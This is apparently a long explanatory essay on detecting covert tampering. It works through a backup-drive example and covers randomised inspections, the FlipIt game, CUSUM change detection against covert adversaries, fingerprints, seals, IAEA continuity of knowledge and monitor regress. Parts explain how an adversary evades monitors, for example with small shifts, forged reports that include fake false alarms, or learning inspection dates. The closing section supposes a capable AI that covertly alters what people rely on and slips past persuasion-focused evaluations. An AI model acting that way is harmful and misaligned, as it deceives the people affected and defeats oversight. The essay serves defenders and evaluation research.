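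She can take this advantage away by keeping the dates secret. She draws a number from 1 to 30, makes her first test on that day of the month, and tests every 30 days from then on. The adversary can still pick any day, but he doesn't know where it falls between two tests, so his change again lasts 15 days on average. But if he sees a single test, or finds a note of one in her diary, he knows all the later dates.

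She can instead make the test dates impossible to predict. Every morning she rolls a 30-sided die and tests the drive if it lands on 1. Let W be the average number of days until the next test, counting today. If today's roll isn't a 1, which happens 29 times in 30, she is in the same position tomorrow as today. So W = 1 + (29/30)W, which gives W = 30. Each roll is independent of the earlier ones, so the adversary's change lasts 30 days on average no matter when he strikes or how many past tests he has watched.

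An adversary who knows nothing about her dates therefore does twice as well against the die as against the secret schedule. This is because a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long gap between tests than in a short one. If the gaps have mean m and standard deviation s, a change made at a random time lasts, on average,

m/2 + s²/(2m).

The result is 15 days with equal gaps, where s = 0, and 30 days with the die, where s is about equal to m. A change made just after a test lasts the whole gap, which averages m days under any schedule.

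The table compares three schedules, each with an average gap of 30 days. The middle one is a compromise in which Ines picks each gap at random between 15 and 45 days.

| Schedule | Average life of a change if he doesn't know the dates | Average life if he strikes just after a test | Chance that such a change lasts 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 100% |
| Gaps of 15 to 45 days | 16 days | 30 days | 83% |
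| Die roll every morning | 30 days | 30 days | 51% |

For a single change that stays in place, rolling a die to decide when to test never finds the change sooner, on average, than regular tests do, but it does take away the adversary's certainty. Suppose the extortionist needs 20 days between ruining the drive and locking Ines's main disk. If she tests regularly on dates he knows, he is sure to get that time. If she rolls a die, he has about an even chance, and if she tests on a regular schedule that stays secret, he has only one chance in three.

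Random tests help much more against someone who can undo the change before an inspection. Suppose a firm stores Ines's backups and saves money by keeping her files on only one day in 30. If it knows the date of her test, it can have the files ready that day and pass every time. If she tests at random and without notice, the files will be missing in 29 tests out of 30. A secret regular schedule is best against a saboteur who can't see her tests, but she needs unpredictable tests for a supplier who takes part in every one. She may still want to limit the gaps between them, because with the die, about one gap in 20 lasts more than 90 days.

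### The game FlipIt

An adversary may also come back after Ines has replaced the drive, and both use up resources each time they act. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models such contests as a game in which two players compete for control of something, such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. A player's score is the share of the time they are in control, minus a fixed penalty for each move. Ines moves by testing the drive and replacing it if it is dead, and the adversary moves by sabotaging it again.

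Suppose an attack is worthwhile for the adversary only if it gains him more than 20 days in control. If Ines tests at regular intervals and he doesn't know the dates, an attack gains him half an interval on average, so he should give up if she tests more often than every 40 days. If he knows the dates, an attack gains him nearly a whole interval, so she has to test twice as often, more than once every 20 days, to deter him.

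Van Dijk and colleagues prove that when neither player learns anything about the other's timing, equal gaps with a random starting date beat independently drawn random gaps with the same average. Uneven gaps waste moves, just as they did for the search engines. If each test sets Ines back the equivalent of one day, neither player has a reason to change schedule when she tests every 40 days and he attacks about every 800. He then controls the drive 2.5 percent of the time, exactly enough to offset the effort of his attacks.

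The result is very different if he learns, each time he moves, when she last moved. Attackers often learn this, as when a stolen password stops working because the owner has changed it. Suppose Ines tests once every 30 days on average, too seldom to drive this attacker away. If her tests are regular, he soon works out the dates, attacks right after each one, and controls the drive almost all the time. If they are memoryless, like the die rolls, knowing when she last tested doesn't help him predict the next test. According to their formulas, his best reply is then to attack about every 69 days, and Ines controls the drive 61 percent of the time.

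Random tests didn't shorten the average life of a single change, but they help a great deal here because the adversary now wants to strike again after every repair. He can't predict the repairs as he could with regular tests, so he either wastes attacks on a drive that is already dead or leaves a working one alone for weeks. If he could watch every test as it happened, he could attack again at once, and she would lose most of her advantage.

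Regular and memoryless tests both drive this attacker away when they run about once every 20 days. Random timing therefore helps mainly when Ines can't test that often. Van Dijk and colleagues put more weight on making the defender's moves easy. They recommend designing systems that the defender can clean or rebuild with little effort, because a defender who moves often enough can leave an attacker with nothing to gain by attacking. For Ines, this would mean having a program do the test restores, so that each one no longer takes an afternoon.

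They also tried having the defender wait for a fixed period after each move and then for a random one. In simulations of 100,000 time steps, this schedule improved the defender's score by 15 to 140 percent over purely random moves, depending on the costs. The fixed period gives the attacker a short safe window, but it keeps the defender from making two moves close together. Whether an even better schedule exists is an open question.

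Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to problems including password resets, the replacement of encryption keys and the auditing of storage companies. In all of these cases, the attacker wants control for as long as possible. But the extortionist needs the drive to be dead only on the day he locks the main disk, and the ransom may be worth far more to him than any number of days in control. Ines may not be able to test often enough to make the attack unprofitable for him. If so, his chance of getting the 20 days he needs is a better guide to how often to test than the score in the game.

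### Watching a noisy signal

A test restore gives a clear result, but many signs of change are ambiguous. Suppose the nightly copy to the storage firm takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the firm quietly moves Ines's files to slower, cheaper disks, the copies will take longer. But one slow copy doesn't prove that anything has changed, and if she complained about every one, she would raise many false alarms (reports of change when nothing has changed). Statisticians call the problem of detecting a change soon after it happens, with few false alarms, *quickest change detection*.

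The standard solution is the CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s. It needs a description of how likely each reading is before the change, q₀, and after it, q₁. It then works as follows:

1. Score each new reading x by log(q₁(x)/q₀(x)), which is positive if the reading fits the changed state better.
2. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero.
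3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

If the readings follow a bell curve and the change would raise their average by one standard deviation, the score is x − ½, where x is the distance from the old average in standard deviations. A 60-minute night scores −0.5 and a 70-minute night scores 1.5. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that the scores average less than zero before the change and more than zero after it. The total therefore stays near the floor until the change, then begins to climb.

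The average score after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, between the two distributions. It measures how much evidence of the change one reading provides. For a shift of μ standard deviations, D = μ²/2. The total climbs by about D per reading, so it takes about h/D readings to reach the threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer very quickly, since the average time between them grows in proportion to e^h, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). If γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, h is therefore roughly log γ, and

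delay ≈ (log γ)/D.

Suppose Ines will accept one false alarm in 10,000 nights, or about 27 years. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21. If the copies slow down by one standard deviation, or 5 minutes, D is 0.5 and she finds out after about 18 nights. If they slow down by half a minute, a tenth of a standard deviation, D is 0.005 and the formula gives about 1,840 nights, or five years.

Caution is cheap when the change is large. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five nights to the 18. But the delay depends on the square of the shift, so by making his change a tenth of the size, the adversary makes the formula's delay a hundred times as long. Ines can't remove this advantage with cleverer arithmetic on the same readings. George Moustakides proved that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. (The worst case includes the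 moment of the change. An adversary who could see her running total would strike when it was at zero.)

She would do better to find a less noisy signal. If measuring the disks' speed directly halved the noise, the same slowdown would be twice as large in standard deviations, and she would notice it in about a quarter of the time.

### Changes kept small on purpose

The approximation assumes that the size of the change stays the same however high Ines sets her threshold. An adversary who knows how many false alarms she tolerates can instead choose a change to suit. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study this adversary with a signal that the monitor watches continuously, for which exact formulas exist:

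time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

detection delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

They measure the damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the time until detection. The table compares the approximation with the exact formulas for 10,000 units of time between false alarms.

| Shift in standard deviations | Delay by the approximation | Exact delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
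| 0.1 | 1,840 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 20,500 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 5,640 | 56 |

For small shifts, the approximation greatly exaggerates the delay. It must be wrong for the smallest shifts, since the monitor would raise an alarm every 10,000 units on average even if nothing had changed. A weaker change requires a lower threshold to keep the same rate of false alarms, and the approximation doesn't account for this. The exact delay for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is about 40 times the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, not the 100 times that the approximation gives.

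Slow change still favours the adversary. A change one-tenth the size does four times as much damage before anyone notices. But very small changes do little harm even if they last, and in the table he does best with a shift of about 0.03. Ramtin and colleagues show that as false alarms become rarer, the most damaging shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ and the total damage grows in proportion to √γ. So if Ines makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, this adversary can do about ten times as much damage.

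Continuous watching is an idealisation, since Ines gets one reading a night. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove similar results for separate readings, where no exact formulas exist. Their results also cover changes that make a signal more variable without moving its average. They call an adversary *covert* if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm. The alarm is then almost useless, because a real change takes about as long to set it off as chance does. The adversary stays covert by making sure that γD, the evidence his change would supply between one false alarm and the next, does not grow when γ grows.

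Even these results are optimistic, because they assume the monitor knows the size of the shift to look for. Suppose Ines sets up the rule for a shift of one standard deviation, so that each reading scores x − ½, and the firm slows her copies by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The average score is now −0.4, and the total keeps falling back to zero even after the change. By the continuous formulas, she would need about 2,800 nights to notice, compared with 605 if the rule were set for the actual shift. She can run several versions of the rule side by side for shifts of different sizes, but each adds false alarms.

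The cover-up is the extreme case. The forged messages look just like the real ones, so the readings have the same distribution before and after the change, and D is zero. Adjusting the threshold or waiting longer won't help, and only a signal the adversary doesn't control can reveal the change.

The defender sometimes needs secrecy too. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) considers someone who has to probe a system to learn whether it has changed, and who wants to detect the change quickly without an adversary noticing the probes. Ines has the same interest in testing her drive unseen, since her secret schedule works only until the adversary catches her testing.

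### What silence is worth

Most of the time a monitor reports nothing, and Ines has to decide how much comfort to take from that. Let p be the probability of a change before she hears anything, and c the share of changes that the monitor would catch. If it never raises false alarms, then after a silence the probability of a change is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 drives like Ines's, 50 have changed and 950 have not. A monitor that catches 90 percent of changes reports 45 of the 50 and stays silent about the other 5 and the 950 unchanged drives. After a silence, then, the probability of a change is 5 in 955, or about 0.5 percent. If an adversary cuts the catch rate to 10 percent, the monitor misses 45 of the 50, and the probability rises to 45 in 995, or about 4.5 percent. The silence is the same in both cases, so if Ines doesn't know the catch rate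 has dropped, she will think a change is about a ninth as likely as it is.

In this calculation, the adversary makes the monitor's silence nearly useless as evidence that the drive works, without making the drive more likely to fail. If Ines trusts the silence anyway, she may skip a test she would have run without a monitor, just as she might if she were overconfident about noticing changes herself.

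She may suspect sabotage without being sure. Suppose half of all changes are accidents, of which the monitor catches 90 percent, and half are sabotage, of which it catches 10 percent. If the monitor reports nothing, the probability that something has changed is 2.6 percent, and sabotage accounts for nine tenths of that because the monitor has ruled out most accidents. The longer a good monitor for accidents stays silent, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from people who know how to avoid it.

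Each additional check without an alert is reassuring only if it has a new chance of catching the change. Suppose there is a 5 percent probability that a drive is dead. If the monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of detecting a dead drive each night, ten nights without an alert lower that probability to 1.8 percent. If the monitor can never detect 90 percent of changes but always catches the rest, the first night lowers it to 4.5 percent and the other nine add nothing. Sabotage is likely to be of the second kind, since the adversary has chosen a method that the monitor can't detect. Ines shouldn't count three months of "backup succeeded" as 90 separate pieces of evidence, because one forger could have produced all the messages.

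A lack of false alarms can be evidence that a monitor's reports are forged. Suppose her monitor has always raised a false alarm every 30 days on average, at random, and has now been quiet for 90 days. The real monitor would go that long without one only about 5 percent of the time. If she initially thought there was a 5 percent chance that someone had replaced its reports with forgeries that never raise an alarm, she should now put that chance at about 51 percent. A careful forger would therefore forge occasional false alarms too, and to do that convincingly he would have to know how often the real monitor raises them.

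## Devices that make a quiet change leave a trace

A test restore shows Ines that the drive works during the test, but it could fail an hour later. She could test more often, but each test takes an afternoon, and an adversary may learn when she tests. She could instead use one of several devices that make anyone who changes the drive leave a trace. These devices differ in what they prove, who has to check for the trace, and what they can't cover.

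### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from an entire file. The widely used method SHA-256 always produces a code of 256 binary digits, and changing a single letter of the file changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint as a given one, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

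In 1992 Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, an early program that used fingerprints to catch intruders. People who broke into a computer often replaced its system programs with altered ones that seemed to work as before. Tripwire reveals this as follows:

1. While the computer is in a state she trusts, the administrator has Tripwire record a fingerprint of every important file.
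2. She keeps the record where an intruder can't change it, for example on a read-only disk.
3. Later, Tripwire calculates the fingerprints again and lists every file that no longer matches.

A match proves only that the file is the same as when Tripwire recorded it. The file may already have been unsound by then. If an intruder alters a file on Monday and restores it on Wednesday, a check on Thursday finds nothing. Somebody also has to read the list of changed files. Ordinary updates change files too, so an administrator may approve a harmful change among a hundred harmless ones.

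Ines could fingerprint her old photographs, which should never change, and compare the copies on the drive with her record. But if she asks a storage firm to send her the fingerprint, the firm could save the right answer, delete the photographs and send the same answer every night. To prevent this, she can pick a few hundred random numbers before uploading the photographs and calculate, for each one, the fingerprint of the number followed by the photographs. Each night she sends the firm a number she hasn't used before. The firm can't work out the answer in advance, so it needs the photographs to reply correctly. A correct reply tells her only that the firm had the photographs that night.

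### Public logs

Only someone who has kept the old fingerprint can use it to detect a change. A public log lets many people look for the same change, so it can protect someone who never looks.

The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, concerns the certificates that tell a browser it has reached the real website of, say, a bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue them. In 2011 an intruder at one of these companies, DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no routine way to find out that a false certificate for its own site existed. Its engineers then designed a system of public logs, which works like this:

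1. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, and the log's operator calculates its fingerprint.
2. The operator joins the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root.
3. The operator signs the root and publishes it.
4. Website owners, or services working for them, search the log for certificates they didn't ask for.

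Changing or deleting any old entry would change the root, so anyone who has kept an earlier root can demand proof that the operator has only added entries since then. The proofs are short because each level of pairing halves the number of fingerprints. About 30 fingerprints are enough to prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one.

Since 2018 the Chrome browser has rejected new website certificates unless they come with signed promises from log operators to publish them. An authority therefore can't keep a certificate secret if it wants Chrome to accept it. Google had already used such logs in September 2015 to discover that a company owned by Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

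The log doesn't prevent false certificates, and it reveals them only if somebody searches it. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of it to different people, who would have to compare roots to find out.

Ines could benefit from a similar log of her storage firm's terms of service, since customers have little reason to reread them. One suspicious customer or journalist could then spot a quiet change on behalf of everyone. But the log would only record what the firm had promised and when, so Ines couldn't learn from it that the firm had stopped making copies.

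### Seals

A tamper-evident seal is a cheap object that is hard to remove and replace without leaving signs, though it doesn't keep anyone out. If Ines puts a numbered seal on the cupboard door and later finds it intact, she has evidence that nobody has opened the door since. The seal would reveal a thief who borrowed the drive for a week and brought it back, which a test restore could miss because it covers only the day of the test.

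She has to examine the seal herself, or send someone who knows what it looked like when she attached it. She also has to examine the cupboard, because the adversary could take off the back panel and leave the seal intact. The seal can't reveal damage that happens without anyone opening the cupboard, such as the drive wearing out or the adversary wiping it over the network.

Published tests give little reason to trust seals by themselves. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested 244 kinds of seal and defeated all of them. One practised person working alone needed about a minute and a half on average, and a seal's price was a poor predictor of how long it took to defeat. But these were specialists who had studied each seal beforehand, and Johnston argued that many seals would do much better if inspectors learned which signs of tampering to look for. In 2011 Andrew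 Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly found that New Jersey's way of using and inspecting seals on its voting machines was not effective at all.

### Messages that have to arrive

In the by-product and reliance cases, the nightly messages stopped and Ines didn't notice. A program on her phone could raise an alarm if "backup succeeded" hasn't arrived by eight in the morning. The adversary then couldn't stay hidden by preventing the message.

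The adversary can still forge the message, as in the cover-up case, so the backup program should sign it digitally. The program signs with a secret key, and the phone uses the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this message. The message should also include a random number that the phone sent the evening before. Otherwise the adversary could record one genuine message and resend it every night.

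A valid signature proves that someone with the key replied that night, but not that the message is true. If the adversary has altered the backup program, the program will sign false reports. The alarm will also go off when the office loses its internet connection, and Ines may start to ignore it if this happens often.

Some companies use the same idea to reveal what the law may forbid them to say. In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit stated that it had never received a secret government demand for information about users. It left that statement out of the next year's report, and readers inferred that it had since received one.

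The table shows when each device would have told Ines about the change of 10 March.

| Device | By-product case | Reliance case | Cover-up case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly question with a new random number, answered from the drive | 11 March | 11 March | 11 March, unless he kept a copy of her files |
| Seal on the cupboard, checked on the first of each month | 1 April | 1 April, if he opened the cupboard | 1 April, if he opened the cupboard |
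| Alarm for a missing message | 11 March | 11 March | Not before 1 June |
| Alarm for a missing signed message | 11 March | 11 March | 11 March, unless he has the key |

### How nuclear inspectors keep a measurement valid

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors have Ines's problem on a much larger scale. They can measure the uranium in a container, but then they leave, and the country that owns the container may be the one that tampers with it.

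Nuclear inspectors try to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) explains this term through the methods that preserve it, rather than in an entry of its own. Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that keep people from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means observation by inspectors or recording devices. As long as both have worked, an old measurement is still valid, because the inspectors have evidence that nobody has altered the item since they measured it and don't have to assume it.

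This saves a great deal of measuring. Inspectors who have to measure again usually take a sample, and the glossary gives a formula for its size. Let N be the number of containers, D the smallest number that someone would have to empty to get a worrying amount, and β the risk of missing all of the emptied ones that the inspectors will accept. They should then measure

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

containers, rounded up. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each with 2 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, so a thief would have to empty 13 containers. To have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of them, inspectors have to measure 33. A thief who took a little from every container instead would have altered whichever ones they picked, but each shortfall might be too small to tell from measurement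 error.

If seals and cameras show that nobody has touched the containers, the inspectors can measure fewer of them. They verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). About 280 inspectors spent 14,600 days in the field that year, so they verified roughly two seals per day in the field, on top of their other work.

More than 17,000 of the seals were passive ones, which have no electronics. The traditional kind, in use since the 1960s, is a metal cap that snaps onto a base and holds the ends of a wire loop. Both parts have unique markings inside. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire and takes it back to Vienna with the seal, so the agency may not learn of tampering until after the visit. With a newer kind, the inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the seal, compares them with new ones on a later visit, and gets the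 result immediately. Active seals record every opening and closing electronically, and the agency can monitor some of them remotely.

The glossary says that inspectors must check the seal, the container and the way the seal is attached. Where measuring again would be difficult, they normally use two forms of containment or surveillance.

The glossary also lists ways a country might hide a diversion, and several resemble events in Ines's story. It might falsify its records or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies. It might also borrow material from another facility while the inspectors are there, much as a dishonest storage firm could have Ines's files ready on the day of her test. An inspector who only measured the material would find the right amount, but a seal on the container could show that somebody had opened it.

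The inspectors also need to discover a diversion before the country can use the material. They estimate the conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts if everything else were ready. The table compares the 2022 glossary's estimates with the agency's traditional timeliness goals, which appeared in the 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
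|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency now adapts its schedule to each country, but its guidelines still call for monthly checks of highly enriched material, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). For metal, a month is longer than the conversion time. This gap is a little less serious than it seems, because the conversion time doesn't include moving the material or assembling the bomb.

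By the same reasoning, Ines should check more often than every 20 days if that is how long the extortionist needs.

### When continuity is lost

A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone has taken anything, since somebody may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. The inspectors find out by measuring the material again, which works only if they can reach it.

Inspectors mostly can't detect quiet changes to Iran's nuclear stockpile. In June 2025, Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites, the United States joined in, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped its inspections. The agency last estimated Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that 60 percent material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards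 Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that the agency can no longer give any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile.

The estimate of 440.9 kilograms may still be right. Nobody has shown that the uranium has moved, but the agency has lost the evidence that connected its old measurements to the present. Like Ines on 11 March, it can no longer claim to know based on its earlier evidence. Ines's ignorance is more dangerous, though, because she thinks she knows. The changes that affected the agency were open, so the inspectors know that their figure may be out of date and keep saying so.

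Satellite pictures are a poor substitute for access. They showed vehicles around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the enriched uranium, but the agency couldn't tell from them what was happening to the uranium. Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report on the location and status of the material after such attacks. Even with a complete report, inspectors would only know where to look and would still have to verify it.

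The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the agency's director general reported that continuity had been lost for more than a year. According to his report, quoted in Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency can't conclude that Iran has diverted nothing.

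A new measurement would give the inspectors a new starting point, but it wouldn't show what had happened since the last one. If they found 400 kilograms where they expected 440.9, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble or somewhere else. Similarly, if Ines found the seal on her cupboard broken, she could confirm that the drive still worked and attach a new seal, but she wouldn't know whether someone had copied her files.

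Continuity can also weaken without breaking. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper from Purdue University and two American national laboratories, treats confidence as a matter of degree, depending on the time since the last measurement, the quality of the surveillance and authentication, and what people know about how the equipment can fail. An intact seal of a kind that Johnston's team could defeat in two minutes should therefore count as only weak evidence against tampering.

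### Between the check and the use

Ines checked the drive on 1 March and needed it on 1 June. Programmers call the corresponding weakness in software "time of check to time of use". For example, a program checks that a user has permission to change a file, then opens the file. In the few thousandths of a second between these steps, the user makes the file's name refer to a different file, which he has no permission to change. The program changes that file anyway, relying on a check that was correct when it was made.

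Checking more often shortens the gap but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the program has to check exactly what it uses. It can copy a file into its own protected memory, calculate the copy's fingerprint, and then use only that copy. But a drive that reads 150 megabytes a second needs nearly two hours to read a terabyte, so fingerprinting a whole drive before opening each file would be impractical.

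Testing a backup only at the moment of use has a worse drawback, which is that there may be no other copy if the test fails. When Ines tried to restore her files on 1 June, the attempt correctly showed that the backup didn't work, but by then she had no other copy. Testing at the moment of use protects people who can still do something else if the test fails. If Ines were about to wipe an old laptop, she should test the backup first, since she could leave the files on the laptop if the drive turned out to be dead. The IAEA describes a system that works this way, comparing a nuclear plant's declarations with the inspectors' data before the operator takes a step that may be irreversible, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut.

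The extortionist decides when Ines will need her backup, so she can't plan a test just before that moment. But she could keep two drives and work from each in alternate weeks, so that everyday use tests them both. She would then discover a dead drive on a Monday morning, while the other still had her files. However, she would have to switch drives every week and take care not to mix up two versions of the same document.

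### Who checks the monitor

Each of these devices replaces Ines's assumption that the drive works with a new one: that the alarm on her phone works, that the secret key is still secret, or that the seal is the one she attached. Any of these new assumptions can become false without her noticing, just as the original could. In the best-known case, operators at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant saw normal readings while the Stuxnet malware was damaging the centrifuges.

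She could add a monitor to watch the monitor, but she would then have to assume the new one works. The IAEA's inspectors deal with this partly by having devices protect one another. Cameras watch the sealed containers, and seals on the cameras show whether anyone has opened them. Some equipment also regularly sends data on its own condition, so the agency can detect faults or tampering early. An adversary interfering with one device then has to deal with another at the same time.

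How much this helps depends on whether the monitors are independent. Suppose Ines has three, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing the sabotage. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that the adversary can fool all of them at once, perhaps because they all report to a phone that he controls. The chance that she hears nothing is then about 2.1 percent, and with ten monitors it would still be 2 percent. Past a certain point, she would gain more by sending one report somewhere else than by buying another monitor.

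Independent monitors therefore don't end the regress. They replace the assumption that one monitor works with the weaker assumption that nobody has defeated all of them. That assumption can also become outdated, for example if the storage firm buys the company that audits it. But independent monitors make the adversary's work harder. He has to learn about each one and get around it without setting off the others, and some adversaries will decide that Ines's files aren't worth the trouble.

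Ines can also test a monitor by causing the problem it is supposed to report. One evening she unplugs the drive without telling anyone. If her phone alerts her the next morning, she has fresh evidence that the monitor works. If she gets "backup succeeded" anyway, either someone is forging the messages or the program is badly broken. To avoid being caught this way, the adversary in the cover-up case would need some way to see that she had unplugged the drive. This is one of the least demanding checks available to her, and she loses only one night's backup.

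At some point she has to stop checking and rely on something. A test restore assumes that her own computer shows her the real files. She could check that on a friend's computer, but then she would have to trust that one. The sensible place to stop is where an adversary would find a change very hard to make or would gain little from it. Stopping there doesn't give her certainty, and the right place depends on who the adversary is, so checks that are good enough against a thief may not be good enough against a government.

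### Choosing what to watch

Ines relies on thousands of things staying as they are, and she can't seal or monitor them all. She can choose which to protect with *assumption-based planning*, a method that James Dewar and his colleagues at the American research organisation RAND developed for the US Army around 1990. The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, including unwritten ones, then looks for those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would need major changes if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning something could plausibly make them fail while the plan is in use.

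For each of these, she chooses *signposts*, events that would warn her that the assumption is failing. She also looks for shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare her for it.

Ines plans to restore her files from the drive if her main disk fails. She assumes that the office will keep its present opening hours, but if they changed she would only have to wait until morning. Her plan depends more on the assumptions in the table. The last column adds a question that matters when someone may be working against her.

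| Assumption | Signpost | Could an adversary hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drive works | A wrong or missing answer to the nightly question | Only if he can answer from another copy of her files |
| The program copies everything she needs | A recent file is missing from a test restore | Only by tampering with the restore itself |
| She can still unlock the backup | Her password fails in a test restore | Only by tampering with the restore itself |
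| She would hear if the copying stopped | No alarm after she unplugs the drive | Only if he can see that she has unplugged it |

Planners using RAND's method can still miss an assumption because it seems too obvious to list. Before 10 March, Ines might never have written down her assumption that she would hear if the copying stopped. The method grew out of military planning, where many signposts are public events, such as a change of government, that an opponent can't easily hide. A signpost for a covert change is useful only if the adversary can't easily suppress it, so "no complaints from colleagues" would be a poor choice for Ines.

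When she can't find a good signpost, she can hedge, for example by keeping a second drive unplugged at her sister's house. At the rate in Pollock's formula, each drive has an 8.4 percent chance of being dead 92 days after a test. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are dead is about 0.7 percent. An adversary on the office network can't reach the second drive, and a burglar would first have to learn that it exists. Her belief about the drive in the cupboard could still become false on 10 March, but she would no longer be relying on it alone. On 1 June she would have lost only the work she had done since her last visit to her sister.

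## What a highly capable AI adversary would add

A burglar or a competent hacker could have done everything that happened to Ines. A highly capable AI might do the same to many people at once, with a better idea of what each of them relies on. Research on how such systems could influence people has mostly focused on persuasion, but a person who resists persuasion could still be harmed this way.

### From resisting persuasion to being safe

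Suppose that no argument, flattery or false report could ever make Ines give up a true belief or adopt a false one. An AI could still make her lose her files:

1. A person who resists all persuasion can still act on a stale belief.
2. An AI that can alter the things she relies on can make her beliefs stale without communicating with her.
3. So it can bring her to act on false beliefs without persuading her of anything.
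4. So her resistance to persuasion doesn't make her safe from it.

The reliance case supports the first premise because the adversary never tried to persuade Ines, so she had nothing to resist. The second premise depends on what the AI can do, which is an empirical question.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is modest. Ines is still better off if nobody can talk her into wiring money to a stranger. Covert change also gives an adversary less control than persuasion does, because it exploits what a person would do anyway. It can make a familiar act harmful, as with the cook and the sugar jar, but it can't easily make someone want something new, so the AI has to find an existing plan it can use.

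Resistance to persuasion can also backfire. If Ines ignores whatever strangers tell her, she will ignore a stranger who truthfully warns her that the drive is dead.

To carry out a reliance case, the AI would need access to the things she relies on, a good idea of which beliefs her plans depend on, and a way to keep the change unnoticed. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

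### What persuasion and manipulation tests measure

Few people come close to resisting all persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI systems moved the ratings about 13 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them 8.3 points. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

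The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a human debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So a person who fears persuasion could partly protect herself by reading less of what an AI writes. That wouldn't help Ines, because the adversary in the reliance case sends her nothing to read.

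These experiments would not detect a covert change. If Ines rated the statement "my backup works" before and after the adversary secretly ruined the drive, she would give the same answer both times, and the adversary's score would be zero. To measure the adversary's success, an experimenter would have to change the facts between the two ratings and then find out whether she had noticed.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which an AI manipulates someone if it distorts, withholds or structures information in ways that undermine informed decisions. The study ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six settings, including negotiations, debates and sales. In the sales setting, a buyer asks five factual questions about a product, and a program checks the answers against a fixed description. A model that answered truthfully and then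 swapped the product for a worse one would get a perfect score, though the test gives models no way to make the swap.

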